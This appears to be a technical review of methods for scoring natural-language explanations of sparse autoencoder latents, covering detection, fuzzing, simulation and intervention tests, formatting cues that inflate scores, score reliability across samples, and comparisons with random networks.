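Human ratings can also miss that a description is too broad. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted texts, on a four-point scale. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. The top rating was for a description that captured the activation of the tokens, which suggests that people saw mostly active texts. If so, they would also have given "the word stop" full marks, and their agreement with the automated scores is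 little evidence of precision.

### Testing with close counterexamples

An over-broad description scores poorly when the inactive texts resemble the active ones. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use similarity search to find such texts, and report that this kind of evaluation exposes biases in existing interpretability methods. For the "stop" latent, suitable texts would be ten sentences in which someone stops a car or gets off at a bus stop. A judge given the description "the word stop" would wrongly accept all ten and score 10 out of 20.

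Counterexamples can improve a description as well as test it. In 2023, OpenAI raised its explanation scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measuring the neuron's response to them and revising the description. Ma and colleagues also revise descriptions repeatedly, using a tree-based method, and write each one in a structured format with separate components.

Another way to find close negatives is to use texts that activate a similar latent. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI used texts from the ten nearest latents, measured by the cosine similarity of their dictionary directions, and detection accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly chance. But similar latents are often active on the same text, and the researchers didn't remove these cases. Some of the supposedly inactive texts may therefore have activated the original latent, in which case the judge was right to accept them.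 The descriptions did have trouble with close cases, but probably less than the drop in accuracy suggests.

A score on close negatives isn't an estimate of precision in natural text either. It depends on how close the negatives are, so two latents' scores may not be comparable if one has much harder negatives. To estimate precision, an evaluator has to apply the description to ordinary text and check how often the latent is active where the description fits. This is easy for "the word stop", because a text search will find hundreds of uses. It is harder for an abstract theme. If the theme appears in one text in 1,000, the judge has to read about 100,000 texts to find a hundred cases.

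A less demanding approach is to have a language model write texts that fit the description and see whether they activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. Texts written from one description, about instructions for web development, did not activate the latent. *SAEExplainer*'s own description named the programming language Dart and specific objects in its code, and texts based on it activated the latent strongly. Neuronpedia described another latent as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

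These two cases were chosen to illustrate the new method's strengths, so they don't show how common such errors are. Generated texts can also miss part of what activates a latent. A model asked for sentences that fit the "stop" latent could write ten with "don't stop" and none with "can't stop". The test would then give a perfect score to a description that covers only half the latent's activity. Generation mainly tests precision, so it works best alongside a test of recall.

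Some descriptions are wrong because they name a theme when the latent responds to a cue that often accompanies it. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this error in latents that have been linked to reasoning. Researchers often find such latents by comparing activity on texts with and without reasoning, but a latent that responds only to words common in the reasoning texts will also pass this comparison. To check for this, the paper inserts tokens into other texts and uses a language model to search for counterexamples. If adding "therefore" to a recipe activated a supposed reasoning latent, the description would need to change.

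### Strong activations can hide other meanings

Explainer models often receive only the texts that activate a component most strongly. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that such examples can create an illusion of interpretability. They found that the top sentences for a neuron in the language model BERT could suggest one clear meaning in one dataset and a different one in another.

Suppose the latent that responds to "Tuesday" and the closing brace now activates more strongly on "Tuesday", but 90% of its activity is on braces. The top 20 examples all contain "Tuesday", so the explainer describes the latent as "the word Tuesday". If the evaluator also takes the test texts from the top tenth of the activation range, detection accuracy is 100%. If the evaluator takes equal numbers from every tenth, the judge recognises only 10% of the active texts, and accuracy falls to 55%.

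Paulo and colleagues report a milder case. Their explainer saw only the top-activating examples for a latent and described it as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. Examples from the whole activation range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the explainer wrote a broader description from them. The narrower description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the broader one scored 0.95 and 0.93. A test using only top examples would probably have hidden this difference.

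But examples from the whole range don't always produce a better description. For a latent related to food and leftovers, they led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. The top examples made the theme clear, and the description generated from them scored 0.89 on both. An evaluator can generate descriptions from both samples, but has to test them on the same texts from the whole range.

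Other methods allow several descriptions for one latent. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent that proposes several explanations, tests them and refines them. Ma and colleagues' structured format can list separate components of a latent's behaviour. Both methods could describe the example latent as "the word Tuesday, or a closing brace in code", which would score close to 100% even on the whole activation range.

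A high score for a description that lists several meanings isn't evidence that the latent is monosemantic, because a long enough list can describe almost any pattern. Scores for descriptions with different numbers of parts therefore measure different things. Paulo and colleagues note that their scores don't account for length, although they think shorter descriptions are generally more useful. An evaluator testing whether a latent has a single meaning should report how many separate meanings the description needs, as well as how well it predicts.

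### One label for 101 latents

A description can be accurate and still fail to identify the latent it describes. McCann found that experts used only 235 distinct labels for his 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Of these latents, 82.1% share their label with at least one other, including 101 labelled "plural nouns".

McCann reports an average of 3.07 latents per label, but this understates how much latents share labels because it counts every label equally, however many latents have it. A latent picked at random has a label that applies to more than 20 latents on average. This lower bound can be calculated from the sizes of the 15 largest groups of latents with the same label.

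He also expresses the loss in bits. If N is the number of latents and n_a is the number with label a, the information that a label gives about which latent it refers to is

I = log₂ N − Σ (n_a / N) log₂ n_a.

Identifying one of 722 latents takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits, or 70%, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely latents. Even if the experts had used all 235 labels equally often, the labels could have supplied only log₂ 235 = 7.88 bits.

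In practice, some of this uncertainty disappears because researchers know which layer and which part of the model a latent comes from. The 101 "plural nouns" latents come from 18 locations, so knowing the location leaves about six candidates on average. But ten latents in a single location share the label "she", so knowing the location wouldn't help distinguish them.

### Can a detection score notice a shared label?

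McCann proves what he calls collision invariance. Let f and g be two latents with the same description, E(f) = E(g), that are active on exactly the same texts in a test set T. Then any score S that depends only on the description and on which texts are active satisfies

S(f, E(f), T) = S(g, E(g), T).

The proof is immediate because the score receives identical inputs for both latents, but it relies on the strong assumption that they are active on exactly the same texts. One "plural nouns" latent in the corpus is active in algebra and another in several languages, so their activity would differ on a reasonable test set. McCann expects latents with the same label to have similar activity, and therefore similar scores, but he doesn't measure either.

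Detection may also be better at catching this label than his argument suggests. Plural nouns are so common that a random text of 32 tokens will often contain one. A judge that uses the description "plural nouns" for a latent active only in algebra would wrongly mark many inactive texts as active, so the score would be low. Detection is more likely to fail with labels for rarer things, such as "stop", that several latents share.

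A broader point survives without the proposition. Detection compares a description with the activity of one latent, so even a perfect score can't show that the description fits that latent better than others. McCann proposes a discrimination score to test this directly. For each latent f, the evaluator finds the k latents whose active texts overlap most with its own, measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of texts that activate both latents divided by the number that activate at least one. For each such neighbour g, the evaluator picks a text t⁺ that activates f but not g and a text t⁻ that activates g but not f. The judge estimates from f's description how likely each text is to activate f. The score is the share of pairs in which t⁺ gets the higher estimate:

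S_disc = (1/k) Σ_g P[J(t⁺, E(f)) > J(t⁻, E(f))],

where J is the judge's estimate. McCann expects about 0.5 if the description fits both latents equally well. But the formula counts a tie as a failure, so a judge that gives both texts the same estimate would score 0. Counting ties as half would fix this.

The score also requires texts that activate each latent without the other. If f is active only on "don't stop" and g on every "stop", no text activates f without g, so the evaluator can't form a pair. The same is true of two latents that are active on exactly the same texts, as the invariance proposition requires. To tell such latents apart, an evaluator would have to use activation strength, individual tokens or effects on the output.

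McCann's alternative requires no further calls to the judge. It divides the detection score by the number of latents with the same label. If 101 latents are labelled "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 becomes 0.95/101, or about 0.009. This penalises an accurate label severely, and the penalty grows whenever someone labels another latent the same way. An explainer can also easily avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural" for one latent and "plural forms of nouns" for another, although the descriptions mean the same thing.

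### How serious are shared labels?

McCann studied only human labels and didn't calculate a detection or discrimination score for any latent. He expects automated labels to repeat at least as often, because automated explainers work from fewer examples and are designed to get high prediction scores. But the human labels average three words, while many of Paulo and colleagues' automated descriptions are whole sentences, which should be identical much less often. Sentences with different wording can still fail to distinguish two latents.

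The corpus may also contain unusually many similar latents. Thirteen of its 15 most common labels concern singular or plural forms, and the other two are "he" and "she". A random sample of latents would probably cover more subjects and repeat fewer labels. A smaller problem is that McCann lists 470 latents from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, a total of 747, and the single duplicate he mentions doesn't explain why only 722 remain.

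How much a shared label matters depends on its use. A researcher who wants to find every latent related to plural nouns needs a broad label, and 101 unrelated descriptions would make the search harder. But anyone who claims that a model uses "the plural noun latent" to choose a verb has to say which one. Several latents may also have the same function at different layers, and a shared label would then correctly reflect redundancy in the model, as McCann acknowledges.

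### Predicting activity and predicting effects

A description of when a latent is active may not predict what happens when someone changes its activation. For example, a latent that is active on "Tuesday" could make the model more likely to write a clock time, or it could have no effect on later layers. Its detection score would be the same in both cases.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL in two ways. The observational test checked whether a neuron was active on all and only the texts that referred to the described concept. The intervention test checked whether the neuron carried information about the concept that affected the model's behaviour. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect. This is an old result about neurons, which are often polysemantic, so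 it doesn't show that descriptions of SAE latents fail equally badly. But Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, still describes the validation of latents as largely correlational, and proposes using repeated ablations to test whether a latent is causally necessary.

Paulo and colleagues designed intervention scoring for latents. The model continues a prompt x twice, once normally and once while the researchers change the latent's activation. A scorer model reads each continuation and calculates the probability of the description z. The score is the average increase in log probability:

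S = Eₓ[log p(z | changed continuation) − log p(z | normal continuation)].

If the description "words about reputation" becomes four times as likely after the changed continuation, that prompt contributes log 4, or 1.39 nats, to the score. A very strong intervention can make the model repeat one word, which is trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention.

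In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b, the latent that makes the model write about reputation had a detection score of only 0.6, although its effect was easy to describe. Across latents, fuzzing and intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated. This suggests that latents whose inputs are easy to describe tend to have effects that are slightly harder to describe, at least in this layer. An evaluator who kept only latents with high fuzzing scores could therefore discard some with the clearest effects. The correlation doesn't show that a good description of activity predicts effects badly, because each latent had one description for fuzzing and another for the intervention.

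The word "causal" can also refer to the effect of the input on a latent. *SAEExplainer* treats strong activation on generated texts as evidence of causal validity, but this shows only that the texts activate the latent. To learn how the latent affects the model's output, one has to change its activation and observe the result.

Even latents with a large effect on the output can be specific to one training run. Researchers often rank latents by ablation, setting each one to zero and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several SAEs on GPT-2 with different random seeds. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents in one run had no close match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. They traced this to a single direction that accounts for most of the variance in the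 model's activations. Each SAE rebuilds that direction from a different group of latents, whose contributions in other directions partly cancel.

In four models, removing only a latent's contribution outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage from removing the whole latent. Removing one latent therefore seems to do damage mainly by upsetting the cancellation. A description could then predict a latent's activity well, and removing the latent could badly harm the model, even if the model doesn't use the concept described. The problem didn't appear in two Gemma models, where the direction was less dominant and 87 to 92% of the 50 most important latents recurred. An intervention is more informative if it changes the output in the specific way the description predicts, such as producing more words about reputation, than if it only makes the model worse.

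## How much of a score comes from the way the test was built?

To calculate an explanation score, an evaluator has to choose texts, cut them to length and, for fuzzing, mark some of their tokens. If these steps make active texts look different from inactive ones, a judge can answer correctly without using the description. If an equally reasonable choice of texts would give a different score, the score depends on the sample as well as the latent.

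### A rule that ignores the description

Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing tests on SAE latents from GPT-2 small. A typical test has 20 texts that activate the latent and five that don't, each 17 tokens long. Neuronpedia cuts each activating text around the token with the strongest activation, so that token is usually in the middle. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen examined 500 randomly chosen latents and found the strongest activation on the centre token in 91.3% of the activating texts.

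Chen then scored a rule that answers yes if the centre token is marked and no otherwise. Its balanced accuracy, which gives active and inactive texts equal weight, was 0.979. The LLM judges, which had read the descriptions, averaged 0.838. The rule uses no information about what a latent means, so a judge's score of 0.84 on these tests is not by itself evidence of a good description.

Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. In an active text, the software marks every token with at least 30% of the text's maximum activation, which nearly always includes the centre token. In an inactive text, it picks positions at random, but it resets the random number generator for each one, so it marks the same positions in every inactive text of a test, and almost never the centre.

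This part of the reconstruction assumes that Chen identified the right version of the code. If the positions did vary, an average of 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would include the centre token about 21% of the time. The rule's balanced accuracy would then be 0.880, and the rule would beat the judges in only 523 of 1,001 tests, which is not a statistically significant majority.

The number of marks is also a cue, and it doesn't depend on the reconstructed positions. Inactive texts have 3.6 marks on average and active texts have 1.9. They differ because the software marks only the stronger active tokens in active texts, but counts all active tokens when it sets the number of marks for an inactive text. A rule that uses only the number of marks does nearly as well as the centre rule.

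| Source of the fuzzing tests | Rule based on one position | Rule based on the number of marks | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, default settings | 0.978 | 0.944 | No stored results |

The Gemma tests are newer and use texts of 127 tokens with the peak anywhere. The centre rule is therefore close to guessing, but the number of marks still reveals the answer. These results cover only 27 tests of 12 latents. Delphi, EleutherAI's current software, no longer centres its texts by default, but it marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every inactive text and in only 4.3% of active ones. A rule can therefore score well by answering yes whenever that token has no mark. Delphi also showed the explainer ten of the 50 test examples for each latent, because it reset the random number generator before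 choosing each set.

### How much can the marks give away?

Suppose a rule uses only one property of the marks, such as their number. Let P₊(s) be the share of active texts in which this property has the value s, and P₋(s) the share of inactive texts. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV = ½ Σ |P₊(s) − P₋(s)|,

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The balanced accuracy (BA) of any such rule then satisfies

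BA ≤ (1 + TV)/2.

Suppose 60% of active texts have one mark, 30% have two and 10% have three, while the shares for inactive texts are 10%, 30% and 60%. TV is ½(0.5 + 0 + 0.5) = 0.5, so no rule based on the number of marks can exceed a balanced accuracy of 0.75. The rule "yes if there is exactly one mark" reaches 0.75 because it accepts 60% of active texts and rejects 90% of inactive ones. The bound holds because balanced accuracy depends on the difference between the shares of active and inactive texts that a rule accepts. That difference is largest when the rule accepts exactly the counts that are more common among active texts.

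An evaluator can remove the cue by giving each inactive text the marks from a randomly chosen active text of the same length. TV is then zero on average, so by the bound every such rule has an expected score of 0.5. Chen derived this method but did not build or test items this way.

### Which texts are active, and which tokens?

Simulation doesn't use marks, but the position of the peak is still a cue. On the 500 GPT-2 latents, a prediction of 1 for the centre token and 0 for all others has a correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

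The simulation data that OpenAI released for GPT-2 XL neurons contain a different cue, because each neuron's file starts with the five texts that activate it most strongly. For 400 neurons, predicting activity on every token of those five texts and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it can't have used this cue. But the result shows that a prediction can score higher than GPT-4's without distinguishing between the tokens of a text.

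Chen also calculates the highest score possible for predictions that are constant within each text. It is η, the square root of the share of the variance in activation that lies between texts. For the 400 neurons, η averages 0.288. Any simulation score r can be split into two terms:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation between activations and predictions within texts, computed after subtracting each text's average from both. The correlation between the texts' average activations and average predictions is r_b, and η̂ is the equivalent of η for the predictions. The second term can be high even if the judge can't identify which tokens in a text are active.

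### Did the judges use the cues?

Judges may not use a cue even when the data contains one. In the tests of the first 50 latents, Chen found 16 items per judge where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Three LLM judges each accepted nine or ten of the 11 active texts with no mark in the centre, and rejected all five inactive texts that had a mark there. They therefore rarely followed the rule, though 16 items are very few. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. The judges tended to be more accurate on latents where the counting rule also did well, with rank correlations of about 0.3. This could mean that they used the cue, or that some latents are easier for both the judges and the rule.

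Chen also tested whether the position cue changes which latents score highest, using a criterion set in advance. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Across 49 latents, Jev's simulation scores on Neuronpedia's texts had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the scores from the centre rule, but 0.73 with its own scores on texts without the cue. By the criterion, the test did not show that the cue changes how the latents rank. It could have missed a moderate effect, because on artificial data it detected the cue every time only when the cue's weight in the scores was at least 0.7.

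A scorer trained on such data can learn to predict activations largely without the description. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's texts to predict which tokens activate a latent. It scored 0.526 on latents it had not seen, while the same model trained with blank descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as high. On ordinary text without the position cue, the model trained with descriptions scored only 0.193.

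### Natural text and shuffled descriptions

Joining Neuronpedia's short texts into longer passages doesn't remove the position cue, because the peaks are then at the centres of the joined pieces. Predicting activity there scores 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476. Chen therefore cut 64-token windows from fresh web text, with the peak at a random position. Each latent normally got five active windows and five random ones. Predicting activity at the best single position for all latents, chosen with hindsight, scored only 0.015 on these windows.

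Jev scored 0.331 on them with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, where each latent gets another's description. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both models clearly used the descriptions. Jev also beat η, which was 0.166 here, and most of its score (0.285) came from distinguishing tokens within a text. Llama did not clearly beat a rule that uses the true activations to pick the best position for each latent, but no real scorer would have those activations.

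The developer of Jev has not disclosed Jev's architecture or training data, so the result is hard to interpret or reproduce in the long run. Chen reports no affiliation with the company and presents Jev as proof that a scorer can pass these checks, not as a recommendation. When Chen tested two open models of the same type on the GPT-2 XL neurons, they did no better with the right descriptions than with shuffled ones.

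The shuffled control shows whether a scorer uses the description, but a comparison with simple rules is needed to show whether its score is higher than one could get without the description. On Neuronpedia's texts, Jev and Llama both scored well below the centre rule in simulation, even though Jev lost nearly all its score when the descriptions were shuffled. A low score with shuffled descriptions also doesn't rule out the use of a cue, because a judge might reject every text that doesn't fit the description and rely on the position of the mark when a text does fit.

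The position cue may also raise scores without changing the ranking. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's texts for the same 49 latents, and 44 of them scored lower on natural text. The natural windows are longer and include a larger share of random text, so the cue may not account for the whole difference.

### The same test with different examples

A test without these cues can still give a different score each time someone builds it. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* by repeating simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity tests while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 latents per experiment. Their purity score measures whether the texts that activate a latent most strongly are the ones a judge says express the concept.

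The study compared four corpora: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and source code from GitHub. It also drew five samples of ten examples from each latent's 100 strongest, used two models to write the descriptions, and reworded each description three times. Gemini Flash was the judge throughout.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent).

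If the latents' true scores have a variance of 0.03 and changing the examples adds a variance of 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. An ICC near zero means a latent's score in one run provides almost no information about its score in another.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
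| Model that writes descriptions | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Simulation and detection scores were fairly stable when only the wording changed, but fuzzing scores were not, even though the new wording was meant to be equivalent. Simulation was least reliable across draws. One Pythia latent's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 across five nearly identical descriptions about algebraic equations and variable assignments, so comparing the descriptions would not have revealed the problem. But the simulation results may not apply to the usual version of the test, because the prompt that van der Ben and colleagues print calls for one number per text, not one per token.

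The ICC across draws also needs careful interpretation, because scores shifted for whole draws at a time. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, and the five draws ranked in the same order on Apertus. If the examples had been drawn independently for each latent, averages over so many latents should differ by only a few hundredths. The shifts more likely came from something all latents shared, such as the random seed.

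If one draw shifts every latent's score equally, the ICC falls but the ranking stays the same. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call the form of ICC used here for draws "invalid and misleading" when there are such shifts. Removing the shifts, based on the published averages and standard deviations, raises the ICC for simulation only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. The scores would still be unreliable, but a negative ICC doesn't show that latents ranked high in one draw tend to rank low in the next.

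### Stable averages, unstable rankings

Average detection scores on Apertus stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 across the five draws, yet the ICC was 0.07. A researcher who looked only at the average would think the test was very reliable, but would choose different latents from each draw.

The small number of test texts is one reason. With ten active and ten inactive texts, each wrong answer changes the detection score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation of the scores across latents. Averaging several draws would improve reliability. If their errors are independent, the average of m draws has a reliability of m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC). Reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws for detection on Pythia and 40 on Apertus.

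Researchers often study only the highest-scoring latents, so van der Ben and colleagues also measured how much the top k overlap between two runs, using the Jaccard similarity J (latents in both sets divided by latents in at least one). For random sets drawn from N latents, they take k/(2N − k) as the chance level. The lift is J divided by this level. With 239 latents and k = 10, two random top tens share about 0.4 latents on average. The lift for simulation across draws was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, so the top tens from different draws overlapped no more than expected by chance. The shifts between draws don't explain this, because adding the same amount to every score can't change a top ten. By comparison, when only the wording changed, the top tens for detection shared about nine latents.

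### Does the procedure matter more than the SAE?

Papers often use average explanation scores to compare types of SAE. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the variance in scores came from each part of the procedure and how much from the choice among three SAE architectures.

The choice of architecture accounted for 0 to 3% of the variance in seven of the eight combinations of model and metric. The exception was detection on Apertus, for which the paper reports 15% in its table and 11% in its text. In simulation, the sampling of examples alone accounted for about half the variance in both models.

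These percentages depend on which alternatives Van der Ben and colleagues compared. Including source code among the corpora probably increased the share due to the corpus, and more dissimilar SAEs would have increased the share due to architecture. The percentages add up to about 100% without counting differences between latents, so they describe only the variance from the factors in the experiment. The researchers call their estimates approximate because they didn't test every combination of factors.

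Van der Ben and colleagues describe the differences between architectures on Apertus as small, but their averages and standard deviations imply a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations in detection between two of the SAEs. The architectures may therefore not be equally interpretable, but the experiments show that someone who compares two SAEs on one corpus with one draw can't tell whether a difference comes from the SAEs.

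### Real specialisation or noise?

A low ICC across corpora can reflect real differences in how latents behave rather than a fault in the metric. A latent for assembly language may have a clear meaning in source code and rarely activate on Wikipedia, so its score should differ between them. A latent can also activate on different subjects in different corpora. One Pythia latent's description was about bacteria and infections on the Pile and about computer viruses on GitHub, and its simulation scores were high on both. Van der Ben and colleagues accept that some of the variation across corpora may be real specialisation of this kind.

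They argue that specialisation can't explain the difference between the Pile and C4, because both are general web text. The average simulation scores on Pythia were similar, at 0.71 and 0.67, but the ICC remained poor. They also report a top-ten lift of 0.68 for this pair in both models. But in their table, 0.68 is the value for all four corpora on Pythia, and the value on Apertus is 0.97, so the exact overlap between the Pile and C4 is unclear.

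The Pile also includes scientific papers and source code, so specialisation could still play a small part. Comparing two random halves of the Pile would rule it out. The experiment with repeated draws is close to that comparison because every example came from the same corpus, and the rankings still changed.

### What a paper should report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist that covers the corpus, the number of active examples and how the evaluator chose them, the number of independent draws, the model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability. A paper should also name the judge and print its prompt, which they kept fixed in their experiments. If the paper measures stability with an ICC, it has to say which form, because *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten,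 each with different assumptions.

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest minimums of 0.5 for ICC and 2 for lift. These are low for anyone who wants to study individual latents. When they changed the model that wrote the descriptions, detection on Pythia passed both, with an ICC of 0.75 and a lift of 2.6, but the two top-ten lists shared only one latent. Reporting the number of shared latents would make this small overlap obvious.

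A paper should report the length of the test texts, the position of the peak, the proportion of active texts and how tokens were marked. It should also report whether the evaluator put the usual beginning-of-sequence token before each text. When Chen recalculated activations for Neuronpedia's texts without this token, their typical correlation with the stored values was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when the token was included.

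A paper should report each score alongside two others from the same items: the score with shuffled descriptions and the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation. For simulation, it should also report the correlation within texts. A fuzzing score of 0.84 means much more if the best rule gets 0.55 than if it gets 0.98. To compare two SAEs, an evaluator should build both tests the same way and repeat the comparison over several draws to see whether the same SAE scores higher each time.

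## Do the scores tell trained components from random ones?

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so a score that measures learned computation should be much lower for its components than for those of a trained network. Repeated draws and shuffled descriptions can't test this, because they don't change the network.

Heap and colleagues ran the test on five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each: the trained model, the model before training ("step 0"), two re-randomised models, and a noise control (the trained model with noise as input). To re-randomise a model, they replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. One re-randomised model kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network.

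They trained SAEs on each version with 100 million tokens of web text and picked 100 latents at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described each latent and then did a fuzzing test. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a correctly marked item ranks above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Detection gave similar results. The paper also lists values for two randomly chosen latents from each of eight layers, and the table below averages them. Sixteen latents per version are too few for a precise comparison, but they show the same pattern as the full results.

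| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing AUROC | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Before training (step 0) | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Trained, with noise in place of tokens | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The high scores are unlikely to come from marks in the test that reveal the answer. Heap and colleagues based their evaluation on EleutherAI's software, whose current fuzzing tests contain marks that can do this. But if Llama had relied on them, it would probably have scored well on the noise control too. The random versions more likely scored higher than the control because each word has a consistent vector in them.

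### The gap narrows in larger models

By contrast, the earlier *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) found that explanation scores were effective at separating a trained transformer from a random one, but its transformer had only one layer. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for the random versions of their smallest models, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. The two results may therefore be compatible. If so, a metric that passes this test on a small model can still fail it on a large one.

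Scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control. It isn't clear why they rose, but Heap and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to recognise. Larger models had larger SAEs because each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the model's activations had dimensions.

One of their own checks gives this explanation little support. On Pythia-1B, they trained SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and allowed 4 active latents per token instead of 32. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their explanation scores were similar to those of the standard SAEs. The check also shows that the score can hardly change when the quality of an SAE drops a lot.

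The size of the gap in the larger models is uncertain, because Heap and colleagues repeated their measurements with several random seeds only on Pythia-70M.

### Low entropy without learning

Heap and colleagues also calculated each latent's token entropy, weighting each token by the latent's total activation on it in the examples that activate the latent most strongly. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, so latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens. In the random versions, entropy was generally lower and didn't rise this way. In the noise control, it was high at every depth.

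Low entropy in a late layer can be a sign that a network has not learned any abstractions. The random networks' latents had lower entropy than the trained network's, especially in later layers, because the random networks did little more than pass on each token's identity. An evaluator who equated low entropy with specialisation would conclude that the random networks were more specialised than the trained one.

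It isn't proof, though. A latent that has learned to respond to "bank" only in texts about finance would have an entropy of zero, and the two printed latents from the trained model's first layer have entropies of 0.01 and 0.05.

The printed latents show how well a random network can score. One latent, from layer 28 of the version with trained embeddings, responds to the ampersand and has an entropy of zero and an AUROC of 1.000. Another, from layer 24 of the version with random embeddings, responds to "vegetables" and scores 0.960.

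Other latents from random networks respond to several unrelated tokens. The description of one lists the year 2009, "governor", "achieved" and the suffix "-ceiver". This description scores 0.979, although the latent is not monosemantic.

The trained model has latents that respond to a wider range of tokens and have a clearer theme. One in layer 16 responds to numbers, with an entropy of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.957. Its description mentions numbers used as identifiers or reference values in formal documents, but the printed examples are nearly all street numbers in Austrian, Swiss, German and Italian addresses. The description of a layer 20 latent is about parts of surnames, but its examples are all about actresses, such as Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. Both descriptions leave out the context that makes these latents look learned, yet both score at least 0.90.

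Across the random versions, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. The relation was weaker in the trained model, because some latents had both high entropy and high scores. In the noise control, entropy was high, scores were low, and the two had no visible relation.

Only the trained model had both high entropy and a high AUROC. AUROC alone doesn't distinguish it from the random models, and in the later layers of the printed sample, entropy alone doesn't distinguish it from the noise control.

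### Are the latents of a random network truly interpretable?

One defence of explanation scores is that the random networks' latents really are interpretable. Any one passage of text contains only a few of all possible words and topics, and a random network may preserve this sparse structure. The scores would then be correct, and the mistake would be to attribute the structure to training.

Heap and colleagues show how this could work. Suppose that an input vector x is a combination of a few active features,

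x = Dz + ε,

where z contains the strength of each feature and is mostly zeros, D contains the features' directions, and ε is a little noise. There can be more features than dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so the output is still a combination of the same few features. We can use an SAE to look for them in the output much as we would in the input.

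This argument covers only matrix multiplication, and a real network also applies non-linear functions. Heap and colleagues therefore generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and passed both this data and Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation through a small random network. Before this step, SAEs could reconstruct the structured data with much sparser activity than the noise. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that a random network also makes noise look sparser.

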